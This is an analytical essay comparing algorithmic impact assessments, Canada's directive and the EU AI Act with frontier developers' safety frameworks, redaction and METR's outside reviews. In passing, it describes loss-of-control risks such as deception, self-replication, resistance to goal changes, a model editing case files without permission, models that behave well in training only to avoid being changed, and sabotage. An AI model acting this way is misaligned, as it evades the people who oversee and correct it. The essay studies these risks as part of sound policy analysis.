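Some important features did not carry over. The Digital Services Act selects companies by their number of users, so a platform doesn't escape its duties when a competitor develops better technology. It does not require that a risk affect the market. It addresses how harm spreads among users, while the AI Act addresses how harm spreads from a model into the products other companies build with it. Article 55 of the AI Act has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's annual audit. The Code's outside evaluators test a model, whereas a platform's auditors check whether the company met its legal duties.

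The Digital Services Act may also have influenced Article 27, since the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law lists the Act among the sources of newer AI assessments. If so, Article 55 is better described as sharing some sources with Article 27, in European law on data and platforms, than as deriving from it. Article 55 added a concern with the capabilities of advanced models.

### Which explanation fits each feature?

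| Feature | AI Now, Canada and Article 27 | The Code and developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | AI Now and Article 27 drew on older impact assessments | Probably convergence, with some influence from product safety law |
| Self-assessment | Common source: older impact assessments | Convergence |
| Tiers that trigger duties | Undocumented for Canada, the only one with tiers | Anthropic borrowed from biosafety, and the Code probably borrowed from developers |
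| Mitigation, then reassessment | Common source: older impact assessments, though with a weaker duty to reassess | Common source: risk management |
| Standard report | AI Now borrowed from environmental and other assessments | Borrowing from model cards and safety cases |
| Outside review | AI Now added it to the data protection model | Convergence |
| Renewal | Common source: privacy and data protection assessments | Mostly convergence |

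Self-assessment is the easiest of these features to explain without borrowing. Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that an assessment relies on expertise and information that only a system's creators have, so firms inevitably have some discretion and a regulator needs their cooperation. The argument applies at least as strongly to a company with an unreleased model. In 2023 hardly anyone outside an AI developer could test its models, so developers would have had to test their own even if they had never heard of environmental impact statements.

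The standard report shows the clearest influence of the fairness tradition on frontier AI, though it owes more to that tradition's documentation practices than to impact assessments. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised a model card for each significant new model, a document that describes the model's abilities, limits, tests and intended uses. Researchers led by Margaret Mitchell had proposed model cards in a 2019 paper, partly so that developers would report how well a model worked for different demographic groups. Developers later expanded model cards into "system cards", and Anthropic says its Risk Reports have much in common with these.

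Outside review arose from different needs in the two kinds of assessment. Reisman and colleagues wanted researchers to find patterns of unfair decisions after deployment. Anthropic turned to ARC Evals before deployment because that group specialized in testing whether a model could copy itself and operate alone. The company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Its August Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but that review is not independent.

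Similar pressures can produce similar rules for renewing assessments. Software changes after release, so any assessment of it becomes outdated. Anthropic originally tested its models at least every three months. In October 2024 it reported that one round had finished three days late because staff wanted more time to draw out the models' abilities, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Canadian officials had similar practical reasons for wanting to review their directive less often. However, in 2024 Anthropic also required a new assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even if six months had not passed, and none of the older instruments has a trigger like that.

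## How did the harms considered change?

The harms changed much more than the procedures did. In 2018, Reisman and colleagues were concerned about people losing a benefit, a school place or their liberty because software assessed them wrongly. Five years later, Anthropic's first policy dealt with catastrophic misuse and with models that might copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help. The table compares the two kinds of harm on four dimensions.

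| | Algorithmic impact assessments and Article 27 | Developers' frameworks and the Code's compulsory risks |
|---|---|---|
| **People affected** | Identifiable people, such as an agency's claimants | Whole populations |
| **Frequency and severity** | Frequent, and serious for a person or family | Rare or unprecedented, with up to many thousands of deaths |
| **Source** | The use of a system in a particular setting | What a model can do or tends to do, whoever uses it |
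| **Main evidence** | Error rates by group, complaints, records of past decisions | Capability tests, scenarios, expert estimates |

An agency can usually find the people its software affects and interview them before launch, and they can complain or sue afterward. Anyone could be a victim of a future epidemic, so frontier AI developers consult specialists in weapons and computer security instead. This partly explains why affected people have such a small role in the newer assessments.

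How often a harm happens determines what evidence an assessor can collect. In the welfare office's test, the software wrongly rejected 9 percent of valid claims from people who write the national language poorly and 3 percent from everyone else. If the office used 1,000 old claims from each group, the gap of 6 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic this way, because none has happened. Even three years without one would reveal little, because if the chance were 63 percent every year, three such years in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). Developers therefore test what a model can do and estimate the rest. Unlike the welfare office's test, which counts the harm itself, a test of biological knowledge covers only one of the things an attacker would need.

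The source of the harm determines where an assessor looks. Software that detects poor spelling is useful if a welfare office uses it to offer interpreters, but harmful if it uses it to judge who is honest. An assessor has to study the office to tell the difference. A frontier developer has less reason to study any one customer, since a single attacker among millions of users may be enough to cause a disaster.

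Large-scale discrimination has features of both columns. It can affect whole populations and come from a model that thousands of organizations use, but it consists of many individual decisions, and an assessor can measure it with error rates. Its classification changed while the Code of Practice was being drafted.

### The Code's list of risks, draft by draft

The experts who led the drafting produced three drafts before the final text. The first two drafts required discrimination to be assessed, but the third draft and the final text did not.

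| Version | Risks on the main list | Discrimination | Other risks to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list | Part of the manipulation risk |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the main list | Providers had to consider them, for example privacy and surveillance |
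| March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; loss of control | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |
| July 2025 (final) | The same four | An example that providers must draw on when they list possible risks | One of five broad types that providers must consider |

The AI Office published the first draft on November 14, 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS. The six risks in the table come from *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice* describes the discrimination item as covering illegal discrimination against individuals and communities.

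The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought even this was too narrow. In its comments on the draft, CDT (2024) called the qualifier "large-scale" unnecessary and pointed to evidence of serious and perhaps intractable bias in existing models. It also asked the drafters to reconsider how they were implicitly weighing the probability and severity of theoretical catastrophes.

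The drafters kept the qualifier in December. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, which left five risks. Its example of large-scale, illegal discrimination was the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems", an example that could have come from an algorithmic impact assessment. The draft also mentioned that a model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many products built with it. It excluded intentional misuse from this risk, so the risk would not have covered an employer who deliberately used a model to screen out women.

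The December draft would also have required every provider to define, for each risk it identified, a tier at which the risk became unacceptable. A provider would therefore have had to decide what level of discrimination was unacceptable, which neither Canada's directive nor Article 27 requires.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed discrimination from the main list of risks. The drafters had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the other risks serious but thought that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt with them better. A provider had to assess an additional risk only if it was both reasonably foreseeable and specific to those capabilities. The draft still listed "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, so bias could count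 as a cause of another risk even when a provider did not treat discrimination as a risk in itself.

Civil society groups objected to the draft within days. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) warned that it would be a poor model for later technical standards because it included fundamental rights only for information. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had selected and would not have to check whether the provider had left any out.

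The final text of July 2025 is a compromise. A provider must list possible risks of five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. The March draft's phrase "potential consideration" is gone, and a provider must now at least consider discrimination before setting it aside. The drafters also helped the case for including rights by adding a list entry for capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" and an acknowledgment that a risk may grow with a model's reach.

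But the final text also makes specificity to the most advanced capabilities an "essential" characteristic of any systemic risk that isn't among the four. A provider can therefore conclude that older models discriminate too and assess discrimination no further. If it instead classifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must set a limit and may not proceed with a model that exceeds it. The provider makes this classification itself, even though it would face the restrictions.

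### What the four compulsory risks cover

The descriptions in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final Code show how far these risks are from a wrongly rejected claim.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** a model contributes if it makes a weapon much easier to design, obtain or release, or makes an attack much more damaging.
- **Loss of control** doesn't require a malicious user. The possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
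- **Cyber offence** includes cases in which a model finds software flaws automatically, writes the code to exploit them and repeats the attack on many targets.
- **Harmful manipulation** distorts what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

Manipulation is the only one of these harms whose description mentions fundamental rights. It refers to exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability. A political campaign that used a model to frighten one ethnic group away from the polls could qualify, but a benefits tool that rejected applicants from that group would not, because it isn't used to change what anyone believes or does.

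### Must a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models?

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. In their statement on the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting call this the core component of the definition. They asked the Commission to say publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They wrote the Code for a handful of companies whose models can do things no other model can, so it is most useful if it covers the dangers that only those companies create.

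The argument about other laws is also reasonable for harms that depend on the setting. The welfare office knows what claims it receives and whether a caseworker reads them properly, which the model's provider doesn't, and Article 27 makes the office responsible. In December the drafters' criteria for choosing risks had included whether a provider could meaningfully assess a risk, and the drafters conceded that a provider might be able to assess some risks but not reduce them.

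Companies had a further reason to prefer a short list. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension in the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to rights, because equal weight would have made providers' costs harder to calculate. Industry was not united, though. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the March draft, the platform company Hugging Face repeated concerns about the selected risks that it had raised since the first draft. It also welcomed regular updates to the Code because they would let companies focus on more immediate problems.

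#### The case against

CDT argues that the drafters read the definition too narrowly. The definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. Providers must also report serious incidents that involve breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a provider may have to report a kind of harm that it never had to assess. CDT sees no need for a separate test of each risk, since these duties apply only to providers of the most advanced models.

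The last point is weak because the definition does contain that test. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) instead says that risks to rights are specifically linked to how developers pre-train, set up and fine-tune general-purpose models. This is a good reason to involve the developer, who, unlike a welfare office, can change the training. But it doesn't show that the risks are specific to the *most advanced* models, since developers train weaker models in much the same way.

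CDT is more persuasive when it argues that other laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act covers a model's provider only if the provider also runs a very large platform or search engine that uses the model. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the dominant platforms, doesn't require an assessment of fundamental rights. The GDPR may not apply to a model if its developer has made the personal data in it anonymous, and regulators decide this case by case.

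Hacker and colleagues also think the Act is too narrow, but they accept that in law a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. A stricter reading would count only the categories of risk that older models do not pose at all. This would exclude even cyberattacks, because older models can help with some of them. The reading they accept is close to the drafters' view, but discrimination could still count as a systemic risk under it.

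#### Do better models discriminate more?

On that reading, the dispute is partly about evidence, which is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which training on feedback reduced some explicit biases in larger models. But implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than in openly prejudiced statements, seems to grow with model size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT families. CDT cites a study of African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers, so a developer that tested only comprehension would have recorded an improvement.

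A model could also cause more discrimination without being more biased, if more agencies use it. Suppose that benefits tools built on an older model and on a new frontier model both reject 9 percent of valid claims from people who write poorly, compared with 3 percent from everyone else. Each agency receives 10,000 valid claims a year from people who write poorly, so the 6-point gap means 600 extra wrongful rejections per agency. Only 2 agencies bought tools built on the older model, because it often misread scanned documents. The new model reads them reliably, so 40 agencies buy tools built on it, and the extra wrongful rejections rise from 1,200 to 24,000 a year.

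- Older model: 2 × 600 = 1,200 extra wrongful rejections a year
- New model: 40 × 600 = 24,000 extra wrongful rejections a year

The new model's ability to read documents has made the harm 20 times larger, although its bias is the same. Hacker and colleagues argue similarly that large-scale discrimination qualifies under the Act because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. The weakness of this argument is that a model can be widely used without being highly capable. If the 40 agencies had chosen a cheap, mediocre model, the same 24,000 families would have lost their benefits, but the risk would not have been specific to frontier models.

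The specificity test gives an even odder result for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Hacker and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40 percent of the time and the more capable GPT-4 29 percent. Since the problem shrinks as models improve, it looks less systemic by the Act's definition, even if far more people rely on the better model. Hacker and colleagues see at best a narrow argument for counting hallucinations as a systemic risk, which is that advanced models' false statements are more convincing.

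When a stronger model appears, an older one may no longer count as one of the "most advanced", even though its users and faults haven't changed. A benefits agency with a three-year contract could easily still be using a model that is two generations behind.

They propose that the law define systemic risk by its effects on society and state separately which providers have to assess it, using thresholds such as computing power, test performance or company size. The Act currently combines the two. Legislators could still exempt small companies, but they would do so openly, for reasons of cost and enforcement. This would be clearer than the current definition, though it would require amending the Act. Until then, the drafters have the better argument about the wording, but the wording doesn't justify excluding discrimination from the definition without looking at how a particular model behaves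 and who uses it.

### Discrimination by Hacker and colleagues' criteria

Hacker and colleagues derive four criteria for systemic risk from research on finance, nuclear safety and complex systems. None of the criteria depends on how advanced a model is. They apply the criteria to large-scale discrimination, and the example of the 40 benefits agencies shows roughly what each criterion would involve in practice.

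Discrimination meets the scale and scope criterion when it affects substantial portions of protected groups across the EU, so a single biased answer does not qualify. The 40 agencies handle 400,000 valid claims from poor writers a year and wrongly reject 36,000 of them, 24,000 more than they would at the rate for everyone else. This is a large number, but the criterion has no numerical threshold for "substantial".

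To count as collective, a harm must exceed the sum of the individual losses. Hacker and colleagues say that discrimination meets this test when it reinforces stereotypes that affect jobs, housing and credit together, so that a group's disadvantages accumulate and eventually change social and political life. If word spreads that agencies turn away immigrants, for example, some eligible families may stop applying, and the agencies will have no record of rejecting them.

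The harm from systematic exclusion is only partly reversible. An apology or a model update can't undo it. The agencies could repay the missing benefits, but a family that lost its home in the meantime may not get it back.

The harm is complex because it spreads through connections that make it hard to predict or contain. Products that software companies build on the biased model inherit its bias and may amplify it. The agencies might also train their next tool on this year's decisions, which would teach it the same errors.

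Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination clearly counts as a systemic risk. The criteria for systemic risk capture something that an average error rate misses, but they are more useful for including risks than for ranking them. All three of the paper's test cases (discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage) qualify, and the criteria don't help a provider with 50 evaluators much in deciding how many should study discrimination and how many biological weapons.

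### A benefits agency with a frontier model

Suppose one of the 40 agencies is the welfare office from earlier sections. A software vendor built the office's tool on the frontier model, which belongs to another company. The tool reads each claim, recommends approval or rejection, and can look up and edit case files. The table assumes that every instrument applies, although a real office would be in only one country, and Article 27 would not apply before December 2027.

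| Harm | Which assessment would catch it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects too many valid claims from poor writers | AI Now's process, Canada's bias testing and Article 27 | The office |
| Claimants don't know that software influenced a rejection | AI Now's process, and Canada's directive from Level II upward | The office |
| The model evades human control and edits files without permission | The Code, under loss of control, if its provider foresees such behavior at scale; the office's own assessment, if somebody thinks of it | The model's provider for the tendency, the office for supervising the tool |
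| Criminals use the same model to attack hospitals | The Code, and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The model's provider |
| All 40 agencies reject the same kinds of people | The Code, but only if the provider decides that discrimination is a systemic risk | The model's provider, if it so decides |
| The office, a bank and a landlord all reject the same person because of the same flaw | None reliably | Nobody for the combined effect |

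The office is in the best position to discover the first harm because it has the old claims and knows the claimants, but it can't retrain the model. The model's provider could reduce the bias for all 40 agencies at once but has the weakest duty to look for it.

The vendor stands between them and, as the provider of a high-risk system, must manage risks to fundamental rights under Article 9 of the AI Act. This duty covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. CDT argues that a bias originating in the underlying model would escape this duty, since redesigning the tool is unlikely to change the model. This seems too pessimistic for the welfare office, because the vendor could choose another model or stop the tool from scoring free text, and both are design decisions. But the vendor would first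 have to know about the bias. According to CDT, the March draft required model providers to document how they looked for biases, but not to share this with companies such as the vendor.

Under the Code, discrimination can still enter a provider's risk assessment after the harm has occurred. If the office discovers that the tool has broken EU discrimination law, and the model's provider learns that its model was involved, the provider has 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office. It must then consider such incidents when it next lists possible systemic risks. Thousands of families may have lost money by then, and the process depends on someone telling the provider, which a claimant is unlikely to do without knowing that software processed the claim.

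All the assessments could miss a harm that a model update makes worse. Suppose the provider releases a new version, and the gap between poor writers and other claimants grows from 6 points to 10. The provider has tested the new version for the four compulsory risks and found no change, and the vendor's code is the same. The office must update its Article 27 assessment if it considers that one of the required elements has changed, but the tool looks identical to the office. Nobody will notice the wider gap unless someone repeats the test on old claims. Canada's scheduled reviews or AI Now's regular renewal might reveal it, perhaps after a year or two.

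The harm in the table's last row is harder to detect because it doesn't appear in any one organization's figures. Suppose the welfare office, a bank and a landlord each wrongly reject 9 percent of qualified applicants who write poorly. If they use unrelated software and their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07 percent. If all three use tools built on the same model and it misjudges the same people, the chance is 9 percent. Out of 10,000 such applicants, all three would reject about 7 in the first case and 900 in the second, yet each organization would report the same 9 percent error rate in both.

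Hacker and colleagues describe this pattern as a systemic risk from a single model, whose errors spread across hiring, lending and other fields. The Code's December draft nearly covered it with an item on single points of failure "due to system-wide reliance on a small number of models". The item is missing from the lists of risks in the March draft and the final text.

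## Who can check these assessments, and do they change decisions?

A welfare office may never notice that it has underestimated its software's errors, so others may need to see its assessment and be able to act on it. The table compares their rights to do so.

| Instrument | Who can read the assessment | Who can comment or test | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now proposal | Anyone | The public comments, and researchers test the system later | Anyone, through an oversight body or a court |
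| Canada's questionnaire | Anyone, including the individual answers | Experts whom the department selects, from Level II upward | Clients can contest decisions about themselves, but the directive has no procedure for contesting an assessment |
| Article 27 | The market surveillance authority; the public sees only a summary, and only for some public-sector systems | Nobody has a right to | Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the authority |
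| Code of Practice | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The AI Office; companies that build on the model can complain to it |
| Anthropic's policy | The public, with redactions | Reviewers whom Anthropic selects | No outsider has a right to |

Canada publishes the most detail, but a reader who spots a wrong answer can do little more than write to the department. The AI Office can act on the assessments it reads, but the public can't tell whether it should have acted. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, claimants can complain about an assessment they have never seen, so they would have to argue from the system's effects. The Act partly makes up for this by giving equality bodies and similar authorities access to documents about high-risk systems. An equality body that notices many complaints about one welfare office could ask for that office's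 assessment.

### Secrecy and its limits

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about training and computing power. The company therefore gives selected evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions with as much evidence as they can. It also says evaluators need special expertise because a model may, for example, behave well in training only to avoid being changed.

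The risk of helping malicious actors can justify hiding how a filter works, but it hardly applies to a company's limit on acceptable risk. The commercial argument is harder to judge. If faster AI development is itself dangerous, keeping research methods from competitors makes everyone safer, but it also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led to a particular redaction.

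In November 2026, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's study of research acceleration. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing material could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a reason not to publish the material did not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

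Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated concern is about competitors, and giving a few members of Parliament a confidential copy would not reveal much to them. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and the committee would need technical advisers to understand the material, but neither problem seems impossible to solve.

Cotra (2026), who works for the evaluator METR, makes a broader case for publicity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for others to copy those practices. In her view, publication would also involve scientists who would suffer from a disaster but have much less to gain than company employees from moving fast. It would let readers judge the evaluators too, making it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra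 thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She admits that full transparency is impossible, and METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how redaction can keep important information from readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less confidence than the public one that the acceleration was below a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That sentence contains no weapon recipe or training method, but it would have shown readers that the company might already have crossed its own threshold.

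#### The terms of outside access

An evaluator with private access can catch such differences, but the company usually sets the terms of that access. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 pilot risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who has both can check whether the redactions mislead the public.

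METR (2026) worked under tighter terms when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It had ten business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. The work was not meant to check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy, but a reader who knew only that an outside group had tested the model could easily assume it was.

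For the study of research acceleration, METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose any redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing parts. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing even though they can't see it.

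Assessments can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before companies deploy them.

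### Two critiques of self-assessment

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst expects companies to use their discretion under an assessment law according to their own "institutional logics". One is the wish to avoid liability. For example, a vendor's lawyer might advise against testing whether benefits software treats people who write poorly worse, because a claimant could use the result in court. Another is the profit motive, which favors a quick assessment that doesn't delay the product.

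Selbst doubts that assessments will make companies reduce harm early on, at least in the short term. But he thinks they can still create records that policymakers can learn from, even if many companies comply badly. Suppose 100 vendors file reports and 70 are nearly empty. If the other 30 describe a test for bias against poor writers, a regulator learns that the test is practical and can require it of everyone. Selbst also expects that regular documentation could gradually change the industry's culture. He wants regulators to learn how companies build software, so that they can ask for records at points when the work pauses anyway.

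The evidence from frontier developers is mixed. The public wording on research acceleration fits Selbst's prediction. But according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in August that its classifiers had an eleven-month gap it hadn't noticed, and it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A company that cared only about liability would have had good reason to leave both out.

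Watkins and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Data & Society, raise a different objection, which would apply even to a company with perfect motives. They argue that an "impact" does not exist until someone decides what to measure, and that this decision also settles who is responsible. For example, if the welfare office reports only its average error rate, nobody has to answer for the gap between people who write poorly and everyone else. They consider the choice of what to measure an ethical one, because an assessor can't measure everything and so has to put some communities' concerns ahead of others'.

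They don't think public participation solves this by itself. An office can hold a consultation just to appear concerned, or the consultation can draw vulnerable people into a process that harms them. Participants may help an office find problems, but the office becomes accountable only if someone can make it respond.

The critique also applies to frontier AI. Anthropic wrote and revised its own definition of a "dramatic acceleration" in research, collected the data, and decided whether it had met the threshold. METR could dispute the measurements but had no say over the definition. Ziosi and colleagues, who specialize in risk management, identify the same problem when they write that the planning stage determines which kinds of impact an organization emphasizes and whom it consults.

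One reply is that institutions can act only on harms they can record, so some simplification is necessary for them to act at all. Watkins and colleagues accept this, and want affected people and experts from several fields to help choose the measures so that what an institution records stays close to what people experience. Another reply is that a law can take the choice away from the assessor, as Canada did by writing the questions itself, but then the people who write the questionnaire decide which harms count.

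### A classroom test of three templates

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of how much an assessment's questions matter. In March 2023, 38 university students completed an assessment during an 80-minute online class. They worked in randomly assigned teams of three or four, playing the roles of machine learning scientist, product manager and user representative. Each team used a template from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed a general-use video chatbot, and the other half assessed one that interviewed job applicants. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

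| Average rating out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement about generative AI | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Concern about generative AI | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Relative responsibility of machine learning experts for addressing harm | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Of the 19 who changed their level of concern, 15 became more concerned. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, there would have been about a 1 percent chance of 15 or more increases. However, teammates influenced each other, so their answers were not independent, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no group that discussed the products without a template, so the discussion alone might explain the changes.

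The differences between templates are more informative. Five students listed stereotyping as a top concern only after the exercise, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which explicitly raised it. Several students who used the US template, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about them. This supports the Data & Society argument, since the people who wrote the templates influenced which harms the students noticed.

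Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three templates didn't apply to it. This complaint was most common among those using the Canadian form, which asks how a department will use the system. One student objected that the Canadian form gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what it had to contain. The study measured opinions in a classroom, so it doesn't show whether a product team under deadline pressure would change its design.

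### What happened with the older assessments

Environmental assessment has the longest record. In 2004, researchers led by Matthew Cashmore reviewed studies of its effectiveness and concluded that it had only a limited role in decisions about project approval and design, mainly because it was weakly connected to the decision process. Watkins and colleagues cite harsher research by Serge Taylor, on how the US process helps development projects go ahead, and by Michael Goldman, on how the World Bank used assessments to make exploitative projects look green.

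Court challenges, which AI Now's proposal relies on, often fail. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permits, studied 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 under the US environmental act and found that agencies won about 80 percent of them. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference in such cases, so challengers may win even less often. But the win rate doesn't count agencies that improved a project because they feared a lawsuit, or residents who had a good case but couldn't afford to sue.

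Privacy assessments show how much depends on the people inside an agency. In 2008, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The same law required both to assess the effects on privacy, but the Department of Homeland Security took the task much more seriously than the State Department did with its electronic passport. Bamberger and Mulligan gave much of the credit to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expertise and some independence. They couldn't isolate the cause by comparing only two departments that differed in many ways, but their explanation fits Selbst's view that the effect of an assessment law depends on the institution that has to carry it out.

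#### Canada's missing assessments

Canada's first problem has been getting departments to publish assessments. In April 2024, four years after the requirement began to apply to new systems, the government had published fewer than 20. A register compiled by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 automated tools at the time, nearly all of them in federal agencies. Many of these tools didn't need an assessment, because they don't contribute to administrative decisions or predate the requirement. But if even one in six did, there should have been about 50 assessments. The government's first register of AI systems, from November 2025, had more than 400 entries.

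The assessments that do exist can't show whether the directive changed the systems. A department may publish a mitigation plan it would have adopted anyway, and projects that officials abandoned after a bad score may never be made public.

Canada's levels would allow a better study than is possible in most countries. A system that scores 50 percent is probably similar to one that scores 51 percent, but only the second needs a person to make the final decision. Researchers could compare error rates and complaints for systems just below and just above this boundary. They would need many more published assessments, and they would have to check whether departments had adjusted their answers to stay below the boundary.

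### Did an assessment ever hold back a frontier model?

Developers have changed their plans for safety reasons several times since 2025, but only some of these changes followed from a formal assessment.

| Date | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards | Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold |
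| 2026 | Anthropic delayed its Mythos model | Safety, according to Anthropic's chief executive |
| By September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training | Incidents in which their models had misbehaved |
| November 2026 | Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | Inadequate classifiers and the risk of unauthorized actions such as hacking |

Opus 4 is the clearest case, because the safeguards followed from a threshold Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic still released the model, so the assessment changed only the conditions of the release.

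The Mythos delay is harder to interpret. In October 2026, Amodei cited it as one of several steps that were good for safety and costly for the company, in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed Anthropic's failings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the steps were costly but thinks that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced the company to take several of them. It is also unclear why Anthropic withheld a model that the August Risk Report calls Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers several possible reasons, so Model 2 can't be counted as a model that failed an assessment.

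Cotra links the slower training to a wave of incidents, which suggests that real failures can change a company's decisions when its own forecasts have not. The assessments may have helped the companies understand those failures, but did not prevent them. The November pause was closer to the procedure in a safety framework, since Anthropic compared its safeguards with the abilities of its upcoming models, but it was voluntary.

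All these cases rest largely on the companies' own explanations. Nobody can know whether public pressure or fear of a lawsuit would have led Anthropic to adopt the same safeguards for Opus 4 without a written policy. The record is also selective, because a company has good reason to publicize a costly delay and less reason to mention a test result that it overrode. A cautious company may both write more assessments and delay more models, even if the assessments don't affect its decisions. Comparing frontier developers that assess thoroughly with those that don't would hardly settle whether assessments change decisions, because there are so few of them.

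### When the reviewer agrees for other reasons

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR examines whether an assessment contains enough evidence to justify a decision. It has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions without being satisfied by the company's arguments.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident, but found several of the report's supporting claims weak. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions. The revision is good evidence that outside review can change a document, although the model was already in use.

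Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions of a survey the argument drew on, about how people used the model, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, which Anthropic could not have used in deciding to release it.

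*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the most important review so far. It came in October 2026 and was fairly light, based only on the internal version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but the reviewers report that it did neither and that they did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

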